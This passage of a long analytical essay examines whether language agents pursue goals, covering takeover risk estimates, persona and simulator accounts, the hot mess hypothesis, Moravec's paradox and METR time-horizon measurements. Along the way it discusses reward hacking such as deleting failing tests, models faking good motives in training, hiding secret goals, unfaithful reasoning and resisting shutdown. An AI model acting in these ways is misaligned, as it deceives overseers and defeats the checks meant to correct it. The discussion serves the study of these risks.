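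Even a determined agent may have no lasting aims. One commenter on Soares's essay compared many human wants to a business that makes apple pies, which forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without resistance when they aren't. Another replied that the owners probably want money, status or security for their families, and that those aims persist. With a language agent, the closest thing to an owner is usually the user, whose aims continue after the session ends. It is much less clear that anything inside the agent has aims that persist in this way.

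Perhaps a language agent can do long tasks even though the model at its core wants nothing, just as a company can complete a project over decades without any employee wanting that outcome for its own sake. But the agent is the whole system, and that system can pursue a goal past obstacles if a harness repeatedly prompts the indifferent model for the next step. The goal's location still matters, because engineers can read and rewrite an instruction in a harness but can't easily find or remove an aim in a network's weights.

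Others object that reward shapes behaviour without becoming what the system seeks. Someone who has often enjoyed writing may come to write habitually without ever aiming at enjoyment. If training likewise gives an agent only habits, those habits might produce strange but harmless behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, since most ways of going wrong don't lead to catastrophe.

Soares agrees that the system needn't seek its reward, and his point about birth control depends on this. The more important disagreement is about what happens in unfamiliar situations. Customers want agents that can cope with them, so developers have a reason to train agents not to flounder. That should make agents better at reaching some target, but the target may not be a good one.

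Some critics think this outcome reflects the beliefs of the people who run AI companies more than any law about competence. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026) argues that many of the early technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were convinced that AI would inevitably have alien motives, and that the companies are now making this true, perhaps unintentionally. But Sam describes the mechanism in much the same way as Soares. According to *Screaming in a windowless van* (Brown, 2026), Sam thinks of the rules for action that a system learns through reinforcement learning as its internal motivation. The reward reflects what a person wanted but leaves so much unspecified that the system may learn to take steps that person would never have approved.

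Companies decide what to train, and they could sell more systems that answer questions and fewer that finish jobs. But even a company with no interest in views about the future of AI would find that persistent agents sell better, because customers want jobs finished.

One of Soares's critics tried to settle the matter with a prediction. They gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to one picked at random from a typical American bookshop. If so, they were 85% confident that this could be done with AI that was still about as much of a tool as GPT-4. Another commenter replied that nobody knew how to measure whether an AI is a tool, and that this was almost the whole disagreement. Finishing a long task shows that a system can keep to a target. To find out whether it has chosen its own aims or has aims that last, researchers have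 to vary the task, the instructions and the setting, and see which aims stay the same.

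## The case that language agents pursue goals only loosely

Some researchers accept that language agents pursue goals but doubt that they do so as single-mindedly as Omohundro's self-improving machine. On this view, an agent might get past one obstacle after another, as Willison's did, without having a goal that lasts beyond the task or overrides everything else.

### Goals in readable text

In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that language agents, then new, made an AI takeover much less likely. They had in mind agents like those in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent starts with an English backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. Its observations, conclusions and daily plans then go into a file, also in English. One agent, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election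 and spent the day asking for votes. Anyone who opened Sam's file could read both the goal and the plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that giving agents goals in plain language helps with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Popov and colleagues tried to train a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent could be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model would distinguish stacking the brick from flipping it.

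An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a well-chosen reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. The same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually chose the gem, though its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. A user can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters, and that keys are only for opening chests.

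The third advantage is that people, or a weaker AI, could read an agent's plans and stop it if it planned to seize power. To illustrate how much these advantages might reduce the risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assumed that someone builds human-level AI, took Carlsmith's probabilities for the last four steps of his argument, and lowered three of them.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
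|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | About 10% | About 0.05% | About 1.9% |

The size of each reduction is the philosophers' own judgement, and because the steps are multiplied together, modest changes to three of them cut the total by a factor of five.

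### When training puts a goal in the weights

All of this depends on the model doing what the text says. One critic imagined an agent whose program made it do the opposite of every task in its file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that people can still interpret such an agent if they know how its program uses the text. That is reasonable when the program is short and handwritten, but finding out how the text is used is much harder when a network trained by reinforcement learning turns it into action.

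They also considered a future model, "GPT-10", that has secret goals and is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party. They thought it would struggle to pursue those goals, because it would not know that its outputs controlled an agent or how the agent worked. Its weights would not change during the task, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, which people could read.

Coding agents no longer fit this description. Codex's prompt lists the model's tools and permissions, and developers train models on records of agents at work. The point about memory is stronger, but if training had built an aim into a model's weights, the model would have that aim in every query without needing to write it down.

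Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wanted developers to invest in language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They foresaw pressure to use reinforcement learning if language agents did badly at skills that take practice, and suggested adding separate reinforcement learning modules for narrow tasks. Developers went further and applied reinforcement learning to the language model itself. This brings back the Lego problem, since an agent could perfectly understand an instruction to repair a program and still delete a failing test.

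A model's written reasoning may not reveal what led it to an answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 avoided the mistake when they tried it. But users often give hints, for example by saying where they think a fault lies.

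Kirk-Giannini, replying to a critic who worried about misuse, has since stressed that his and Goldstein's claim was only about people losing control of AI. Goldstein now also argues that alignment faces serious obstacles. One, which he defends in a reply to critics (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne), is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but leave open whether their behaviour is stable enough to count as promoting goals.

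### Simulators and their characters

If the text doesn't settle what goal an agent is pursuing, the answer depends on what kind of system the model is. Theorists in the 2010s sorted future AI into agents, which pursue a goal without further direction; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. *Janus' Simulators* describes how a writer known as Janus argued in September 2022 that language models are none of these. Janus called them simulators, and compared the model to the laws of physics and its characters to the objects those laws govern. Just as the laws of physics apply equally to every object, a model can continue a story about a smuggler and a customs officer without adopting the aims of either.

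Janus also answered the worry that a text predictor might try to make the world easier to predict. During the first stage of training, the model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, because the next token always comes from the document. Training therefore cannot reward the model for steering events. On this account, only the characters have goals, and each character lasts only until the scene changes.

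This is a good argument about base models, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's outputs affect what follows and training rewards the results.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic extend the idea to finished assistants. They propose that later training selects and refines one character, "the Assistant", from the many that the model has learned to simulate. How each training example changes the model then depends on what sort of character would respond that way. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code also start expressing a wish to harm people. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it then suggests obedience instead of malice. Wang and colleagues found further support inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity that strongly controlled this kind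 of misbehaviour was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

If the account is right, an assistant, like a person, has many goals that depend on the situation. They may also come from fiction. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal, and think the model picked a likely secret for an AI in a story.

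They are unsure whether all of an assistant's goal pursuit comes from the Assistant. If developers train a chatbot to keep users talking for as long as possible, several things could be pursuing that result, or appearing to.

| View | Where the goal pursuit comes from |
|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant, a character who likes long conversations. The model only works out what such a character would write |
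| Router | A simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps the user talking, though no character has that aim |
| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and may have other motives |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for inhuman reasons of its own |

Some evidence against the last view is that trained models mostly behave like base models outside the format of a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a computer file.

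But the Assistant's preferences sometimes show up where the Assistant isn't speaking. In one test, a user's message said a coin flip would decide between a harmless math problem about dice and a plan to poison a city's water, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the message with the result. It gave the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, whereas its base model was typically close to even across many versions of the test. Marks and colleagues think several of the views can explain this.

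They give two reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most goal pursuit. Later training may teach a model little that is fundamentally new, and reusing a character it can already simulate is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025. If Yudkowsky is right that the part of an AI that talks doesn't control the part that does the work, the account has already started to fail.

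### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that very capable systems will pursue any goal consistently. Under his hot mess theory, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People seem to be the smartest animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and change their minds about what they want. He also observed that when language models misbehave, they do something ill-conceived and are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. A small change in the prompt can produce a different mistake.

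Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five scientists, including one of the four, then ranked everything on the lists by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. The six judged coherence by how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

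When Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings, higher intelligence was associated with lower coherence among living creatures, among institutions and among machine learning models. The scientists also judged the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain this gap, because extra intelligence lasts in a species only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. That fits the view that language models lack something evolution gave to animals.

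The survey measured opinions, though, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a pilot. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand fewer of the crow's aims. The question about coherence also combines different ideas, since someone can have many goals without undermining any of them. In a discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one participant agreed that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but noted that it is also more capable.

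A less coherent system can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction that the system applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while a system with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings.

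Sohl-Dickstein thinks we would have plenty of warning about incoherent AI because its faults would be obvious throughout its development. Frequent faults would be, but an agent that wiped a user's files once in 10,000 sessions could pass many tests. Anthropic has since measured how AI models fail, rather than relying on opinions as the survey did.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

Carlsmith (2025) thinks that strange motives need not make AI dangerous. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote when he was about to start a job at Anthropic, responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He accepts that training may leave AI with a mix of inhuman drives, and that letting a superintelligence reshape the future to satisfy them would be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for the easier goal of building an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances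 to seize power.

The motives most important to this case concern actions rather than long-term outcomes. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't lie now, even if telling the truth means they will tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI that just follows instructions would let people shut it down, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. Stuart Russell's hypothetical coffee-fetching robot, by contrast, resists being shut down because it cares only about whether the coffee arrives.

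Such an AI could have an odd concept of honesty. Carlsmith compares it to image-recognition software, which can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. The AI only needs to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, especially those where it could do serious harm.

He also expects models to have some human-like motives, because they learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" early in training. Evolution could not make early humans care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. This difference weakens Soares's comparison with birth control, though an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

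Carlsmith doubts that coherence arguments rule out an AI that follows rules, such as one that always checks whether its next action is a lie. Such an agent can have consistent preferences at each moment, even if no single utility function describes its choices over time. If its rules sometimes lose it money, the losses may be too small to put much pressure on it to change.

Customers will want some agents to pursue long-term results, which creates a more practical difficulty. An agent told to make money legally could often make more by breaking the law, so its task gives it a reason to look for gaps in its rules. An agent that won't lie, for example, might mislead investors with statements that are literally true. Training that rewards persistence could make an agent better at finding such gaps. An AI might also pretend to have good motives during training, or apply its rules badly in an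 unfamiliar situation, and Carlsmith admits that the stranger its motives are, the harder this is to predict. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien drives to refuse power. If people have to rely on early systems in this way, he wants them to restrict what those systems can do and to stop relying on them as soon as possible.

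## Whether what evolved late is easy to build

Step 2 of the five-step argument is that abilities that evolved early are hard to build and those that evolved late are easy. Moravec, Brooks and Zador based this on the history of life and the machines of their time. Engineers have since built software that recognises faces, drives taxis and, as of November 2026, ties knots in rope, so there is now much more evidence to test the claim against.

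### Three reasons a skill can be hard to build

A skill may be hard to build because it needs an enormous amount of computation. In 1984 Moravec thought this was the main obstacle to machine vision. If he was right, machines should be able to acquire such a skill once chips are fast enough, however long ago the skill evolved.

Alternatively, evolution may have had so long to perfect a skill that engineers struggle to match the result. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, develops this idea by comparing the brain with the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds only about 400 megabytes. The genes therefore can't contain the brain's knowledge, so evolution must have improved the brain's design and the way it learns instead.

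Erdil then estimates how much computation that learning takes. If a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, it performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ in its first billion seconds, or about 30 years. By 2024, leading AI systems had been trained with at least this much computation and on far more data. Erdil therefore concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. He expects this only for skills that evolved long ago and made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

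Erdil added the second condition partly because of a counterexample. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He answers that an animal gains little from communicating very well with others who can't, so natural selection did little to improve the skill before human culture began to develop rapidly.

The third possibility is that no large record of the skill exists for a machine to learn from. People have put trillions of words online, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces in their fingers while buttoning a shirt. If this is the obstacle, progress should come soon after someone collects enough demonstrations. A machine might learn the skill without them if it can practise and check its own results.

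| Why the skill is hard | What should make it easier | Prediction for an old skill with a large record |
|---|---|---|
| It needs a lot of computation | Faster, cheaper chips | Possible once chips are fast enough |
| Evolution perfected it | Algorithms as good as the brain's | Still hard |
| No large record exists | Demonstrations, or practice with a way to check results | Fairly easy |

Comparing language with walking can't tell us which explanation is right, because language is both recent and widely recorded, while walking is ancient and people can't describe how they do it. Vision is a better test because it is ancient and valuable to survival, yet the internet is full of photographs. AI became much better at recognising objects in about 2012, when faster chips and more pictures let researchers use ideas largely from the 1980s. This counts against the view that age alone makes a skill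 hard to build. It is consistent with Erdil's view that enough data can make up for worse algorithms, but on that view we can't predict how hard a skill is to build without knowing how much data exists.

### The choice of examples

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. In his view, a proper test would compare how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI. He said the paradox's defenders instead pick tasks that AI researchers find interesting, which mostly come from two of the four possible combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI.

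| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

If each group contained 100 tasks, a task's difficulty for people would not predict its difficulty for AI. But someone who looked only at tasks like soccer and web searches would conclude that whatever is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

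Narayanan sorts tasks by how hard people find them, and step 2 sorts abilities by age, but the neglected tasks also count against step 2. Responding to light is so old that even a sponge larva does it, yet a cheap sensor can measure brightness. Predicting stock prices is a recent pursuit, but Narayanan sees essentially no progress on it. A defender could limit step 2 to abilities that need a lot of brain, which would exclude responding to light. But then the amount of computation an ability needs would explain how hard it is to build, and age would only be a rough guide to that amount.

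Narayanan also doubts that reasoning was ever the easy part. Moravec was thinking of programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks by applying fixed rules. These programs did well in closed worlds such as chess, but failed on real problems that required common sense. Narayanan suggests that the difference may be whether there is a verifier, a way to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and get the result of each one immediately, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately. This is close to the third explanation, because a good verifier lets a machine create its own record. It also fits the rapid progress of AI in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a test.

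### Robots and driverless cars

In 2022 Zador and colleagues pointed out that no AI could fetch a chess set from a shelf, set up the pieces and move them during a game. They expected that matching animals' perception and movement would be "the bulk of the work" in building general AI.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes at each of ten tasks. It kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus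 and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and never got any laundry into the washing machine.

Walking is far older than laundry, so ranking the two tasks by age seems to give the wrong order here. A defender could reply that handling soft cloth draws on an ancient skill with the hands, which shows how hard it is to give a task an age. The walking may also depend heavily on software other than the language model. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Such controllers usually learn to balance by practising in simulation, where a fall does no damage and is easy to detect.

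Results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, each repeated 30 times. According to the Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

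These systems are still slow. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. The researcher Zeyu Shen says in Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that Astra doesn't react well enough to sudden changes. A mouse that took several seconds to respond to an owl would probably be eaten, so evolution's head start may matter most for fast reactions. Faster chips would help AI systems react more quickly.

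Playground's rankings also show an unexpected link between coding, which evolved late, and movement, which evolved early. Language models control robots by writing code, and across 21 of them, the better programmers were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). Brooks expected language and reason to be fairly simple to add to a creature that could already move and sense. Developers are instead adding movement to systems that began with language and code. However, GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points above what its coding scores predict, equivalent to about nine times the odds of outscoring a rival. Playground believes that developers are now training models specifically for robots, although its public results can't confirm this.

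Other evidence suggests that much of what robots lack is knowledge nobody wrote down. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which four language models beat dedicated robot models at following instructions and judging space, but lost to one of the robot models at manipulation tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot chores admits he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but robots did both using only cameras after learning from more demonstrations.

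*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's vision-language-action model of the same name, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its gains over an earlier model include a rise in success from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, but one failure in 25 attempts could be too many for a busy production line. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) also notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts it made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

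Driving has a longer record, since Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers, though he gives no figures. Driving in traffic relies heavily on abilities to see and avoid things that evolved early, so it is another case in which a skill's age did not prevent engineers from building it.

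### Language and thought in the brain

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of evidence that the brain doesn't use language to think. This evidence weakens one reason to expect that a system that masters language will also be able to plan. A set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, handles word meanings and sentence structure. Damage to these areas can cause severe aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. Yet some people with severe aphasia can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about causes and work out what someone else believes. For example, people with aphasia who are shown that 123 becomes 321 can work out that 456 should become 654 (The New York Times, 2024).

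Brain scans of healthy people support this. The language areas are barely active while someone does arithmetic, follows a logical argument or reads computer code. Much of that work instead activates the "multiple demand" network, which supports many kinds of goal-directed behaviour, including solving unfamiliar problems. Conversely, some people with brain damage speak normally but reason badly. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that intact language does not by itself bring the ability to think. Noam Chomsky and some other researchers reject the view that language is mainly for communication.

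This would support the claim that AI built from language lacks agency if a language model were an artificial version of the brain's language areas, able to put plans into words but not to make them. But the comparison fails on computer code. The language areas do little when people read programs, yet language models write programs very well. A model has to predict everything people write, including proofs, repair manuals and programs, so its training also rewards it for reproducing the results of other brain networks.

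Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that language transformed human life by passing knowledge from one generation to the next. That is a reason to expect a machine to learn a lot from text, including something about planning. Suppose a programmer writes that restarting the server didn't help, so the fault must be in the database. A model will predict the programmer's next step better if it keeps track of what they want and what they have ruled out.

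Text is still an incomplete record of planning. People often write down the solution but leave out the ideas they abandoned, and they rarely explain why they worked on that problem rather than doing something else. A model could therefore learn what plans look like without learning to make good ones. Reinforcement learning can fill part of this gap because it doesn't depend on a written record.

The brain evidence also complicates the claim that goal pursuit is old. Fedorenko and colleagues cite estimates that language appeared between 100,000 and 1 million years ago. Several brain networks expanded during human evolution, and the researchers think it plausible that they did so roughly in parallel. A mouse's search for food is ancient, but the ability to plan a research project may be about as recent as language. Carlsmith's argument depends on the kind of planning that a research project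 requires.

### What age predicts about agents in software

An agent that works in software doesn't need much of what evolution perfected. It doesn't have to balance or grip anything, and a file stays where it is while the agent spends two minutes choosing its next action. Slow responses make language models poor robot controllers, but they do little harm when the task is to repair a program.

Pursuing one goal past obstacles should also be fairly easy for AI to learn in software engineering, because people have left a large record of such work and tests can check the result. In December 2024 Erdil listed software engineering among the jobs he expected AI to automate early, because code is plentiful and the skill is too new for evolution to have shaped it. Coding agents have since proved him largely right. Their success can't show which of his two reasons mattered more, since both led to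 the same prediction.

An agent still needs some memory of what it has tried. In the simulated robot contest, a model with a history of its actions put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the history, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. A coding agent's harness supplies this kind of memory as text, so its builders don't need to copy how an animal remembers.

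The harder part may be balancing competing aims for weeks without instructions, which Zador now emphasises. This ability is old, and natural selection has worked on it in every animal, so Erdil's two conditions suggest it will be difficult to build. The lack of a record suggests the same, since few people write down how they divide their attention over a month. There is also no quick way to check whether an agent divided its attention well. If the obstacle is how long evolution has worked on this ability, developers may have to learn from brains, as Zador proposes, but if it is the missing record, companies could start to create one by keeping logs of agents that work for months at a time.

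## How long and how flexibly language agents keep at a task

Zador defines agency as the ability to pursue goals autonomously over long periods. Researchers can test some of this ability directly by measuring how long a task an agent can finish and how well it copes with a situation that nobody has explained to it. These tests reveal little about whose purposes an agent serves, but they show whether systems built on language models can keep working towards a result, which is much of what they lack according to step 3 of the five-step argument.

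### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluator METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length when it has no reliable timings. It then runs an agent on each task six times.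 The tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, and people review any runs that look like reward hacking.

METR then fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which we can rearrange as

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where p(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. For example, if *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

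The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it to be the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

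The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. An agent that succeeds at such a task has to adapt its actions as circumstances change, so it shows at least the outward signs of goal-directed agency.

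### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because so few of its tasks were that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. When METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) appeared, the doubling time since 2019 was about 7 months, with signs of a faster pace in 2024.

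The figures of one hour and 27 hours come from different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. The earlier set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR estimates that choosing different tasks could often have doubled or halved a model's horizon.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

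However, equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

All these horizons depend on tasks whose results a program can check. Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for a new AI test useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, while on coding and optimisation tasks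 they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

This difference matters for agency because an agent can learn from a failing test both that it hasn't finished and, often, what to try next. Someone designing a new test has to decide what is worth measuring and notice when an idea is going nowhere. Animals mostly face problems of this second kind. A mouse finds out whether it has eaten, but it gets no feedback on whether exploring the garage all night was a good choice.

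### What a 27-hour horizon implies about reliability

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that people would want to leave to an agent. To estimate what a 27-hour horizon means at higher success rates, we need a model of how agents fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would take. This could happen if a long task is a chain of steps and a mistake at any step ruins the whole attempt. The chance of success is then

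p(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

which is the formula for radioactive decay, with the time horizon as the half-life. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success. The longest task that an agent can complete with probability *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). With a 27-hour horizon, this comes to 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours, for 80% success. For 99% it is 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes.

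METR's data suggest that even this is too optimistic. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 at both 50% and 80% success rates, and METR's analysis of modelling assumptions implies an estimate at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
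| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 3 hours 50 minutes | Just over 1 hour |

Hamilton (2026) tried a formula in which the failure rate can change during a task:

p(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

This is Ord's model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model he tested, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put most AI models at about 0.6. The table applies each value to a 27-hour horizon.

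| | Constant rate (κ = 1) | Typical AI (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 1 second |
| Chance of completing a 108-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

People with the same horizon as an AI would be more likely to complete very long tasks and less likely to complete very short ones. The one-second figure is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust any of these curves far from the middle. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

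Hamilton suggests that people are better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes as they go, and he found no sign that κ improves in more capable models. If he is right, people and AI differ in how they pursue goals. But the data show only whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. If an agent always completes some tasks of each length and always fails others, its success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer, even if it never corrects a mistake. GPT-5's results near its horizon look partly like this.

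If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then under the constant-rate model AI would complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time about 22 months after first completing them half the time. With κ at 0.6, the delay would be about three years.

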